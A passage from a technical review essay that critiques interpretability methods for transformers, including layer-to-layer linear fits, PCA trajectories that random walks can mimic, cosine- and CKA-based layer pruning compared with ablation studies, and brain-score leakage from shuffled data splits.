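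Even an R² that excludes the residual stream can depend on very little of the output. The most linear block in GPT-2 has a variance-weighted R² of 0.996, but the median R² of its individual output entries is only 0.16, because one direction with very large variance accounts for nearly all of the fit. The first MLP block of Pythia-160m has a lower weighted R², 0.92, but a median of 0.89, so the linear fit holds across much more of its output.

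Whipp also added a small number of products between pairs of inputs to try to capture what the linear maps miss. In half of the 36 blocks, this raised R² by less than 0.01, and the largest gain was 0.13. The nonlinear part of most blocks is therefore not a simple interaction between inputs.

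## Claims about smooth, rotating or low-dimensional paths through the layers

A token's states at successive layers form a path, and some researchers study the shape of that path instead of fitting maps between layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, borrowed this approach from neuroscience, where researchers often treat the joint activity of many neurons as a point moving through space. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 short Wikipedia passages and recorded the last token's state before every attention and MLP block, or "sublayer". Each passage produced 64 recordings, one per sublayer. Each recording has 4,096 entries, which they call units.

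The study found that each unit's value changed little from one sublayer to the next and that units seemed to rotate. It also found that the whole state followed a curved path in two dimensions, and that the network pulled displaced states back towards that path. Layers that added random vectors could produce the continuity, the rotations and the curve, but they could not pull a displaced state back. The perturbation experiment, which tested for this pull, is therefore potentially the most informative part of the study.

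### Continuity of single units

A unit's values at neighbouring sublayers typically had a correlation above 0.8 across the 1,000 passages, even in the earliest layers, and the correlations rose with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts considered this unexpected because the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture singles out its individual entries. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would not change what the network computes.

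But continuity doesn't require a privileged basis. For any direction w,

w·h(l+1) = w·h(l) + w·update(l).

The residual addition carries the state forward along every direction, including the 4,096 coordinate axes. If the update along a given direction is uncorrelated with the state, its standard deviation would have to be more than three-quarters of the state's to bring the correlation between the states before and after the update below 0.8. Uncorrelated updates of equal variance would give a correlation of 0.82 between the second and third sublayers and 0.99 between the last two. Measuring the same correlations along random directions would show whether the coordinate axes are special, but Fernando and Guitchounts don't report this comparison.

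They also found that the mutual information between neighbouring sublayers fell while the correlation rose, and suggested that the model redistributes information. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, including through nonlinear relationships. For normally distributed values, it rises with correlation, from 0.51 at a correlation of 0.8 to 1.96 at 0.99. It also doesn't depend on the scale of either variable. But their printed formula sums probability densities without multiplying by the spacing between points. If their program did the same with a fixed number of points, doubling all the activations would cut the result to a quarter. The fall may therefore reflect only the growth of the activations.

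### Rotations in plots of activation against gradient

Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each unit's activation at each sublayer against its rate of change from sublayer to sublayer. They joined the 64 points in order, added up the changes in the line's direction, and divided the total by a full circle. The average was 10.74 rotations per unit, but about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers 1,000 times for each unit. They concluded that units trace "unstable periodic orbits", loops that a system would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it.

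If a quantity is plotted on the horizontal axis and its gradient on the vertical axis, any rise and fall traces a clockwise loop, whatever caused it. The point moves right in the upper half of the plot while the quantity rises, because the gradient is positive, and then moves left in the lower half as the quantity falls.

A random walk circulates for the same reason. Let s(l) be its step at sublayer l, and let the gradient be half the difference between the next value and the previous one, which is the usual numerical definition. The line from one point to the next then has the direction

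(s(l), (s(l+1) − s(l−1)) / 2).

The next line has s(l+1) as its first entry, which appears with a plus sign in the second entry above, and its own second entry contains s(l) with a minus sign. Because of these shared steps, each line tends to turn clockwise from the one before. If the steps are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the average turn is √2/8 of a circle, or about 64 degrees. A path of 64 points has 62 turns, so a random walk should make about 11 rotations, close to the 10.74 that Fernando and Guitchounts found in Llama. Their printed formula counts clockwise turns as negative, so 10.74 is presumably the absolute value. If the gradient were the difference between one value and the next, a random walk should make about 8 rotations.

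Shuffling the points must make the average rotation zero if each activation keeps its original gradient, because every order is as likely as its reverse, and reversing a path reverses its turns. If Fernando and Guitchounts had recalculated the gradients after shuffling, the shuffled values would still have turned clockwise on average. Their result was near zero, which suggests that they kept the original gradients. This control shows that the order of the layers matters, but that is also true of a random walk.

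A better control would keep the size of each change in a unit's activation but randomize its sign, then add the changes up again and recalculate the gradient. The argument for this control rests on the arithmetic of random walks rather than on measurements of Llama, whose updates vary in size and partly cancel. Fernando and Guitchounts report no such control, and nobody else seems to have published one for the rotations of single units. Fernando and Guitchounts leave the rotations out of their later conference paper.

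Even if the real count differed from that of a matched random walk, "periodic orbit" would be a doubtful description. A periodic orbit belongs to a system that applies the same rule at every step, but each layer of Llama has its own weights. The outward spirals that Fernando and Guitchounts describe could simply result from updates that grow with depth.

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute. In 2012 Churchland and colleagues reported that activity in the motor cortex rotates when a monkey reaches, and proposed this as a basic feature of how the cortex produces movement. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalysed those data from 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach, and found that the neurons reached their peak activity in roughly the same order in every reach. Curved paths remained after they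 shuffled the reaches separately for each neuron. Simulated neurons with random response sizes also produced rotations when they peaked one after another, but not when they all peaked together. The rotations were a real pattern, but they revealed little beyond the order of the peaks.

### A random-walk control for whole states

The closest published control comes from Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*. They compare attention to gravity, and predicted that a word's path through the layers should bend. They followed one noun or verb in each of 100 sentences through 12 models of the BERT family. For each word they also generated 1,000 random walks with the same step lengths but random directions. They counted turns of less than 80 degrees (nearly straight) and more than 100 degrees (sharp), and divided the length of each path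 by the distance between its ends:

| Model | Turns | Under 80° | Over 100° | Length ratio | Length ratio, random walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1,100 | 25 | 20 | 5.29 | 3.42 |
| BERT large | 2,300 | 527 | 106 | 10.07 | 4.72 |
| DeBERTa base | 1,100 | 21 | 236 | 2.71 | 2.63 |

Almost all turns in the random walks were between 80 and 100 degrees. Successive updates in these models therefore do not point in independent, uniformly random directions. The high length ratios suggest that updates often undo earlier ones.

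That doesn't establish that attention curves the space. Di Sipio and colleagues write that their control accounts for anisotropy, but it uses uniformly random directions, which remove the anisotropy. In 768 dimensions, two random directions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle. If the updates were random but confined to 50 dimensions, about 11 per cent of turns would be under 80 degrees and another 11 per cent over 100. In BERT base, only about 2 per cent of turns fall in each range.

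Normalisation could also explain the length ratios. BERT's rescaled states can't keep growing as a random walk does, so each step must partly reverse earlier ones, which makes the path long compared with the distance between its endpoints. The stricter control described earlier, which takes each layer's update from a different token, would preserve the anisotropy, but a fair control for BERT would also need to rescale the state after each step.

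### Why principal components turn random walks into curves

Fernando and Guitchounts drew the path of the whole state using principal component analysis (PCA). This method finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Plotting the first two components reduces data with thousands of dimensions to a two-dimensional plot, in which Llama's states followed a consistent curve.

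Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a random walk also gives a smooth curve. In a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps, independent steps are almost at right angles to one another. If every step has length 1, the squared distance between the positions at steps i and j is therefore close to |i − j|. Because these distances fix the shape of the path, all such walks have nearly the same shape, and PCA gives nearly the same picture of each. Over n steps, the position on component k at step t is proportional to

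(1/k) × cos(πkt/n),

and the component's share of the variance approaches 6/(π²k²) as the walk gets longer.

| Component | Half-cycles of the cosine | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 3.8% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.4% | 89.0% |

The first component runs from one extreme to the other, while the second moves away from its starting value and then returns to it. Since cos(2x) = 2cos²(x) − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. A researcher could easily read the first component as a process that develops steadily with depth and the second as one that peaks in the middle layers. The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* (2025) reports seeing this interpretation of layer-by-layer activations. It proposes the random walk as the null hypothesis for any network with residual (skip) connections.

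The result holds for steps drawn from any distribution with finite variance, as long as they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. Llama has 64 sublayers and 4,096 dimensions, so its updates could satisfy this condition. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also show that if the walk has a steady drift, the first component captures the drift and the others behave as they do without it. If the steps grow, the curve should remain smooth but the later points should lie further apart, as they do in Fernando and Guitchounts' pictures.

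Fernando and Guitchounts' 1,000 passages are not 1,000 independent confirmations of the curve, because the paths of tokens that share a trend over depth will follow the same curve. Such a trend would be a real regularity of the model, but we could not tell from the curve's shape what the layers compute.

Smoothness alone can have the same effect. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's demonstration that PCA finds wave-like components in data that contain no waves, which Shinn called phantom oscillations. They can arise when signals change smoothly over time or space, or when copies of one signal are slightly out of step. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the second case. Suppose neuron i responds as a(i) × z(t + τ(i)), where z is a single bump of activity and τ(i) is a small shift in time. This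 is approximately

a(i) × z(t) + a(i) × τ(i) × z′(t),

where z′ is the bump's rate of change. PCA can therefore return both the bump and its rate of change as components, although the neurons share only one signal. The same could happen if units of the residual stream responded to one event at slightly different depths.

### How many dimensions the path really has

By the formula above, two components capture 76 per cent of the variance of a random walk that moves equally in thousands of dimensions. A path that looks orderly in two dimensions is therefore weak evidence of low-dimensional dynamics, but it is part of the reason Fernando and Guitchounts describe the dynamics as remarkably low-dimensional.

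*High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (Moore and Ahmed, 2017) describes this problem in research on H3N2 influenza. Virologists had mapped the virus's evolution by how well antibodies against one strain recognise another. Two-dimensional maps predicted unseen measurements about as well as maps with more dimensions, which made the evolution seem low-dimensional. Moore and Ahmed simulated a random walk in 100 dimensions and got the same result.

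They then tested a way to recover the true number of dimensions. They applied PCA to only the first half of the walk and measured how much variance each component captured in the second half. In a walk that moved equally in 100 dimensions, the first component lost most of its dominance. In another walk, 14 dimensions had 100 times the variance of the other 86, and the method revealed those 14 when they averaged the results over stretches of 25 steps.

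For Llama, this would mean finding the components from the first 32 sublayers and applying them to the last 32. If the path lay near a plane, the same two components would capture most of the variance in both halves. Holding out passages instead of layers would not be enough, because the new passages would follow the same average path. Fernando and Guitchounts held out passages to test their second method, a network that compresses each state into two numbers and reconstructs it. Those two numbers could mostly encode which layer a state came from.

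In a high-dimensional random walk with equal steps, the average squared distance between two points grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. Moore and Ahmed also found this relationship in the influenza data, and simulations suggested that a random walk of fewer than ten dimensions was unlikely to have produced the data. Applying this test to a transformer would require allowing for updates that grow or cancel each other.

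A related claim is that later layers use fewer dimensions. Fernando and Guitchounts found that a given number of components explained more of the variance in later layers, and *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* cites them for the claim that the stream's effective rank collapses with depth. But Fernando and Guitchounts calculated the components from all the layers together, and the later states are larger. Suppose early states vary only along direction A with variance 1, and late states only along direction B with variance 100. The first component is then close to B, so it explains nearly all the variance in the late layers and almost none in the early ones, even though each group varies along only one dimension. Running PCA separately at each layer would avoid this bias. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020) warn economists of a similar problem in *Spurious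 Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, where persistence produces spurious relationships in the eigenvalues of large covariance matrices.

### Studies that check components against something else

A curve that matches a random walk may still contain information. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* points out that when a process develops in stages, the turning point of the second component tends to fall at the midpoint of that development, even if this is far from the midpoint in time. Another commenter suggests comparing the components with those of shuffled data, but ordinary shuffling destroys persistence, so it makes a random walk look significant. The best evidence comes from measurements that don't depend on the shape of the curve.

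In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt, drawing the rules from a fixed set whose size varied between models. With sets of intermediate size, the models first approached ridge regression, a general method that works for new rules, and later specialised in the rules they had been trained on. Carroll and colleagues applied PCA to the models' predictions over the course of training, and cited Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein in warning that PCA of time series "requires care".

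The researchers calculated what ridge regression and the specialised solution would predict, and plotted both on the same graph without using them to find the components. Models trained on few rules went straight to the specialised solution, while those trained on an intermediate number of rules bent towards ridge regression first. The bend coincided with a fall and then a rise in the error on new rules, which was measured separately. A random walk could produce a bend, but wouldn't explain why it pointed towards a known solution or matched the change in error. The study concerns paths through training, but the same checks would work for paths through layers.

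In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) addressed phantom oscillations in networks that predict properties of atomic nuclei. The vectors for proton and neutron numbers formed a helix in the first three components. The researchers note that phantom oscillations are recognisable because each component has a different frequency and the lowest frequencies have the most variance. Their components also separated even proton numbers from odd ones, so neighbouring numbers differed sharply, which smoothness can't explain.

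They also kept only the first few components of the activations, set the rest to zero and ran the remainder of the network. The network kept most of its accuracy with relatively few components, so these contained most of the information needed for its predictions. This doesn't show that the network uses the helix itself, which they tested separately by stretching the helix and changing its radius. The predictions changed in ways that resembled terms in a standard formula for nuclear binding energy.

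### What moving the state can show

Fernando and Guitchounts' perturbation experiment can test whether updates depend on the state, which pictures of undisturbed paths can't show. If updates don't depend on the state, as in a random walk, a displaced state will stay displaced by the same amount at every later layer. If it returns towards its original path, the updates must have responded to the displacement, which would be evidence about mechanism.

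For each of several layers, they chose a grid of points, typically 100, in the plane of the first two components. For each point, they replaced the state with the corresponding one and followed it through the next 12 sublayers. The prompt was "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

Their two papers describe the results differently:

| Layer of perturbation | Original paper | Conference paper |
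|---|---|---|
| 0 | Highly variable, often far from the normal path | Pull towards the original position |
| 7 | Recovery | Pull towards the original position |
| 15 and 23 | Recovery | Systematic movement, but not back to the original position (reported for "later layers") |
| 31 | Even larger deviations than at layer 0 | No separate result |

The papers agree only on layer 7. The conference paper calls the result preliminary and says more work is needed to find out what this behaviour means for the model's computation.

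The method also makes recovery hard to interpret. A point in the plane fixes only two components, so Fernando and Guitchounts set all the others to their average over every layer and passage. This erases most of the state's information about the text and produces a state that may never otherwise occur in the network. They acknowledge that the model may respond differently to subtler changes. A state could also return to its normal position in the plane while remaining far from normal in the other 4,094 dimensions, and they do not report whether the model's next-word predictions recovered.

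A simple control would add the updates recorded in the undisturbed run to the displaced state. The displacement would then stay constant, so any reduction when the model computes its own updates from the displaced state would come from updates that responded to the displacement. Comparing the model's predictions in these two runs would show whether that response helped restore the output.

Fernando and Guitchounts also suggest swapping in states from other texts, which keeps the states realistic. When Prakash and colleagues did this with their stories about drinks, the network answered according to the swapped-in pointer instead of correcting the change. At least some displacements therefore persist because later layers use them. A general tendency to return to an average path can't fully explain how the network processes its states.

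## Claims that similar layers do little, and what interventions show

The states before and after a layer are usually almost the same. The residual addition produces this similarity even when updates are noise, so similarity alone does not show that the layer is redundant, meaning that the network would work about as well without it. Many researchers have inferred redundancy from similarity, but they can test it directly by removing the layer and measuring how the network behaves.

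### Pruning by similarity

In 2024 two groups used this inference to shrink models. Men and colleagues' method, ShortGPT, scores each layer by how far it turns its input,

importance(l) = 1 − average over tokens of cos(h(l), h(l+1)),

and deletes the layers with the lowest scores. *Prune&Comp* (2025) gives the same measure as the cosine itself, so that a high value marks a redundant layer. It also describes a variant by Gromov and colleagues, who compared the states before and after a run of consecutive layers and deleted the run with the highest similarity.

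Other papers adopted this reasoning. *GatePrune* (2025) applies it to attention blocks separately and calls those with high cosine similarity "highly redundant". Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, found very similar states in the upper layers of a small image classifier and suggested that removing those layers would reduce accuracy only slightly.

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* uses similarity to decide which layers to train. It calls a layer idle if the cosine between neighbouring states is above 0.94, and says that such layers "add little or no new information". By this rule, eight or ten of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct are idle, depending on the task. But the rule would also classify every layer from the ninth onwards as idle in a network whose updates were all equal in size and unrelated to one another.

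The study rounded the idle layers' weights to four bits, which leaves each update roughly as it was, and also trained those layers alone. It never removed them. Training only the eight idle layers raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 50 to 65 per cent, while training only the 20 "active" layers raised it to 68 per cent. On a logic test, training the idle layers added just 2 points and training the active ones added 12. The GSM8K result shows that the idle layers can strongly affect the answer, at least after training.

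### Why a small update can matter

Suppose a state is (100, −1, 0) and a layer adds (0, 2, 0). The cosine between the old and new states is 0.9998, so ShortGPT would delete this layer early. But if a later layer favours "yes" when the second entry is positive and "no" when it is negative, deleting this one reverses the answer. Another layer that adds (0, 0, 60) to the original state turns it much further, to a cosine of 0.86, but the network can do without that layer if nothing later depends on the third entry.

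More generally, let g be the gradient of some output, such as the score of a particular word, with respect to the state after layer l. For a small update, deleting the layer changes that output by approximately

−g · update(l).

The cosine between neighbouring states depends on the update's length and its angle to the state. It contains no information about g, which depends on the later layers.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, proved that a layer can have an importance score arbitrarily close to zero and still be essential. For any dataset whose inputs all differ, and any score above zero, there is a transformer that gets every answer right but gets every answer wrong without its lowest-scoring layer, which has exactly that score. As in the example above, later layers amplify a tiny change, while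 other layers make large changes to entries that don't affect the answer.

A proof that such a network exists doesn't show that trained networks resemble it. Hinostroza and colleagues therefore removed single layers from three language models and measured accuracy on ten tasks, leaving out the outermost layers, which obviously matter. If similarity were a good guide, removing layers with higher importance scores would reduce accuracy more, so the score and the change in accuracy would have a strong negative correlation. The correlations were −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, so the score accounted for 21, 5 and 2 per cent of the variance. Layer 16 of OLMo has a very low importance score, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66 per cent.

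They also report that similarity gave layers the wrong rank in 93.8 per cent of cases. The correlations are more informative than this figure, because even a good score would seldom put each of 28 layers in exactly the right place. A random ranking would be wrong 96.4 per cent of the time.

The same mismatch appears in robotics. *Shallow-π* (Jeon, Choi and Kim, 2026) studied an 18-layer model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The states at layers 1 and 2 were more alike than those at layers 16 and 17, but skipping at the earlier pair caused a much larger drop in the robot's success rate. The model produces each movement by removing noise in several steps. Similarity between layers varied across these steps, so no fixed similarity threshold could identify layers that were safe to skip at every step.

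### What centred kernel alignment measures

Other claims of redundancy rest on centred kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity score that Usama and Jung used. Let Z hold the states at one layer, with one column per text and the average state subtracted, and let Z′ hold the states at another layer for the same texts. In the common linear version, which Jiang and colleagues set out,

CKA = trace(Z′ᵀZ′ · ZᵀZ) / (‖ZZᵀ‖ × ‖Z′Z′ᵀ‖),

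where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm and ZᵀZ contains the dot product of every pair of texts.

The numerator also equals ‖Z′Zᵀ‖², the sum of the squared covariances between entries at the two layers. With a skip connection, Z′ = Z + U. If the updates U are uncorrelated with the states, Z′Zᵀ equals ZZᵀ and the score reduces to ‖ZZᵀ‖ / ‖Z′Z′ᵀ‖. When the states and the updates each vary equally in all directions, the score is 1/(1 + r), the same as the R² of copying, so small updates give a high CKA even if they are pure noise.

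Two layers can have a high CKA even without a skip connection, because they process the same texts. Suppose half of the texts are English and half Chinese, language accounts for a fifth of the variance at each layer, and the rest is spread evenly over 100 directions and is unrelated between the two layers. The best linear map from one layer to the other would have an R² of 0.20, but with enough texts CKA would be about 0.86. CKA is so much higher because it squares the covariances, which gives the one shared direction far more weight than its share of the variance.

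Layers with high similarity often do have little effect when skipped. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) examined 26 protein language models, which are transformers trained on amino-acid sequences. They compared CKA with how much skipping each layer changed later layers at other positions in the sequence. Groups of layers with little effect also had high CKA. These were mostly late layers, except in the ESM3 family, where they were mostly the earliest.

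CKA and ablation results should agree to some extent, because a small update raises CKA and removing it causes only a small disturbance. But removing an update can affect later layers and the output to different degrees.

### Following the effect of a skipped layer

Csordás and colleagues measured both effects in Llama 3.1 70B. They ran each mathematics problem with and without a given layer, then compared the later layers' updates and the output probabilities. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and ten problems, because a layer might matter only occasionally.

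In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen token and measured the effects only on later tokens. This isolates information that the layer passes to later positions.

| Effect of skipping one layer on | Layers in the first half | Layers in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers, any token | Large | Small |
| Output, any token | Large | About as large |
| Later layers, future tokens only | Large | Almost none, except for a few layers at the top |
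| Output, future tokens only | Larger | Very small |

Csordás and colleagues conclude that layers in the second half work mostly independently to refine the prediction of the next token. Logit lens results support this, since intermediate predictions start to approach the final one at about the depth where the effect on future tokens disappears. The small effects are convincing because they are maximums, so no token in any of the ten problems showed a large effect. A large maximum could come from a single unusual token.

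The cosine between neighbouring states is very high in both halves, so it could not have revealed this pattern. The relative size of the updates is a better guide, because it drops at about the same depth as the influence on later layers. But small updates don't justify deleting the second half, because its layers matter about as much to the current prediction as those in the first half.

Csordás and colleagues also looked for direct links between layers by removing one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer, without letting the resulting changes spread further. A few pairs of layers showed strong links, and some were far apart, as we would expect if the stream carries content unchanged until a later layer uses it.

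Not all models divide into two halves this way. In Qwen 3 32B, the lower layers seemed not to use one another's outputs from earlier tokens. The model began combining information from earlier tokens only at about layer 40, and from then on the outputs of all the lower layers seemed to matter.

### Replacing, swapping, deleting and merging

Skipping a layer is only one way to test whether it is redundant. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared it with two others. Replacement copies one layer's weights over another's, which tests whether one layer can do the other's job. Interchange swaps the positions of two layers, which tests whether their order matters. Garcia scored each change by how far it shifted the model's next-word probabilities, then used the scores to choose layers to delete. The table shows how much perplexity rose after deleting three layers:

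| How Garcia chose the three layers | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 10% | 40% |
| Replacement | 48% | 39% |
| Cosine between input and output | 20% | 490% |
| At random (one draw) | 17% | 40% |

In Qwen3-8B, neighbouring layers could often be swapped but could not replace each other, so the two tests picked different layers. The 10 per cent figure also depends on an extra rule that kept the deletions within one region of the network. When the deletions were spread out, perplexity rose by 15 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests were equally useful, and neither clearly beat choosing layers at random.

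The cosine score did worse than the random choice in both models, but the collapse in Llama may come from how Garcia calculated the score. Garcia's version picked layers 2, 3 and 5, whereas the fine-tuning study found the highest similarity between layers 20 and 30 of a closely related Llama model. CKA also did badly. The three layers it selected in Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 24 per cent.

Merging layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium gave the most extreme result. These layers were the best substitutes for each other of all 276 pairs. Deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by only 5 per cent, but averaging the weights of the two layers into one raised it by 677 per cent. Whether two layers are equivalent therefore depends on the intervention.

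### How many layers a model can lose

The strongest evidence for redundancy is that models often still perform well after many of their layers are deleted. Csordás and colleagues cite Gromov and colleagues' finding that removing half of a model's layers did not significantly affect its MMLU score, although its performance in mathematics fell. Hinostroza and colleagues deleted 22 per cent of Llama-3-8B's layers and kept accuracy above 75 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. They selected the layers by measuring how much accuracy on training examples fell when each one was removed. When they selected layers by cosine similarity instead, accuracy fell after fewer deletions.

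These results show that some layers are dispensable for some tasks. Removing block 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41 per cent on a set of mathematics problems but by only 1 per cent on a set of programming tasks. Garcia found that removing layer 17 from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by just 2.5 per cent. The model kept about 96 per cent of its accuracy on HellaSwag but only 75 per cent on LAMBADA, where it must produce the exact last word of a passage. Multiple-choice tests such as HellaSwag can miss this damage because the model only has to rank the right option above a few others.

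In their robot study, Jeon and colleagues found that an 18-layer model failed once they skipped more than three layers, even though they skipped the least important ones first. But when they trained a six-layer model to imitate it, the smaller model's success rate was less than one percentage point lower. The task evidently doesn't require 18 layers, but the trained 18-layer model still depends on most of its layers.

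Csordás and colleagues found that, among 132 language models, deeper ones performed better even after allowing for width. Extra layers therefore seem to help, even though each has a small effect.

### Whether harder problems use more depth

Csordás and colleagues tested whether late layers have small effects on average because they matter only for hard problems. They computed a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on future tokens. With 20 examples per level, the score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question.

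In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define effective depth as the layer at which a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. Gahtan and colleagues use the same term for a different measure. Hu and colleagues located this layer in three ways: where updates stop opposing the state and begin to reinforce it, where the intermediate prediction is about halfway to the final one, and where the top five words begin to overlap with the final top five.

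As a share of all layers, effective depth was fairly stable across model sizes. It was no greater for competition mathematics than for everyday text, and no greater for models trained to write out long chains of reasoning than for models without that training. However, the three definitions disagree. For the largest base model on GSM8K, they give effective depths of 73, 91 and 94 per cent of the layers. For one small model, the second definition gave layer 20 on everyday text, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on competition problems. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability. None of the three definitions involves an intervention, although their layer-skipping experiments supported the same conclusions.

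*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* used a more controlled task and reached a partly different conclusion. The models read short family stories and completed a sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with one word. Each answer required combining a chain of two to ten relationships, and longer chains were harder. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed the right answer several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference.

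The study also changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original state at a single token and layer to see whether the original answer returned. In most models, information about the relationship moved to other tokens at earlier layers when the chain was longer. Training on the task made the link between depth and difficulty clearer, especially when it changed all the weights. However, models that had all their weights changed lost their general language ability.

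The evidence for adaptive depth in ordinary pretrained models is therefore real but limited. The study suggests that Hu and colleagues missed it because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over all the words of an answer. This is plausible because many words in a written solution are easy to predict even when the problem is hard.

### The limits of interventions

Skipping a layer tests whether later computation depends on what the layer wrote, because the output changes only if it does. A high R² can't show this. Two problems can still distort the result, one by exaggerating the layer's importance and the other by hiding it.

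Skipping a layer can push the state outside the range on which later layers were trained. If a layer adds the same large vector to every token, that vector contributes nothing specific to any text, but later layers were trained with it present and may fail without it. Replacing the layer's update with its average over many tokens would keep the vector and remove only what is specific to the text. Another check is to retrain the model briefly after the deletion. In Qwen3-8B, Garcia recovered 48 to 60 per cent of the perplexity lost to deletions with 200 steps of light fine-tuning. At least some of the damage was therefore easy to repair, but the remaining layers could have either adjusted to unfamiliar inputs or relearned the missing computation.

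The opposite error occurs when other layers compensate. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring updates partly cancel. When one layer is missing, the next may therefore have less to undo. One layer can also make up for the loss of another. When a standard pruning method tested GPT-2 Medium's layers one at a time, layers 2 and 3 looked the least important. Deleting layer 3 alone raised perplexity by about 5 per cent, but deleting both raised it by 63 per cent. Even layers without such an obvious partner can do more damage when deleted together. Deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1, 6.5 and 5.4 per cent, a total of 17 per cent, but deleting all three raised it by 22 per cent. A ranking based on single deletions can't predict these combined effects. Csordás and colleagues' test of direct links changes one layer's input and holds everything else fixed. This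 prevents the layers in between from compensating, but it also means the test doesn't show what the whole network would do.

Deleting a layer also removes everything it writes, so researchers can't tell from the result which part of the update mattered or what the layer computed. Answering those questions requires narrower interventions, such as restoring one state in a family story or swapping in the pointer that Prakash and colleagues studied. These interventions change a chosen piece of content and leave most of the network's activity as it was, and the researcher can predict which answer the model should give.

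## Predicting brain recordings from model activations

Researchers can test a claim about a model by skipping one of its layers, but they mostly rely on regression to compare models with the human brain. Like activations, brain activity persists from one moment to the next. In one influential group of studies, this persistence produced much of the published fit.

### How brain scores work

In a typical study, researchers record people's brain activity while they read or listen to a text. The researchers then run a language model on the same text, take its activations at one layer, and fit a linear map from them to each recorded signal. Most use ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, because a layer often has more entries than there are recordings. The brain score is the map's accuracy on recordings left out of the fitting. Some studies report this accuracy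 as a correlation, and others as an R² measured against the average of the training recordings.

In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three datasets:

| Dataset | Recording | Text | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | fMRI, one scan per sentence | Short passages, in two experiments | 384 and 243 sentences |
| Fedorenko | Electrodes on the brain's surface | 52 separate sentences | 416 words |
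| Blank | fMRI, one scan every two seconds | Eight stories | 1,317 scans |

fMRI tracks blood oxygen, which changes over seconds. GPT2-XL, the 48-layer GPT-2, predicted the recordings best. On one dataset it accounted for 100 per cent of the explainable variance, the variance left after allowing for noise in the recordings. Models that predicted the next word better also had higher brain scores, and Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Untrained transformers also scored surprisingly well, which suggested the architecture itself might be brain-like.

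### A model that contains no language

Schrimpf and colleagues split their data at random. Such a shuffled split can put the first and third sentences of a passage in the training data and the second in the test data. In the Pereira experiments, neighbouring sentences began only eight seconds apart, so any brain activity that lasted through the passage, whether or not it was related to the text, would help predict the recording for the second sentence. A contiguous split, like a split by document, keeps each passage entirely in either the training data or the test data.

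Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, measured how much this matters by building a set of features that encodes only which sentences are close together. They started from an identity matrix, which gives every sentence a feature of its own. Within each passage, they then smoothed the matrix with a bell-shaped filter, so that nearby sentences share features. They call the result the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model, or OASM. Here is a simplified version for two passages, A and B, of three sentences each:

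| Sentence | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Feature 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

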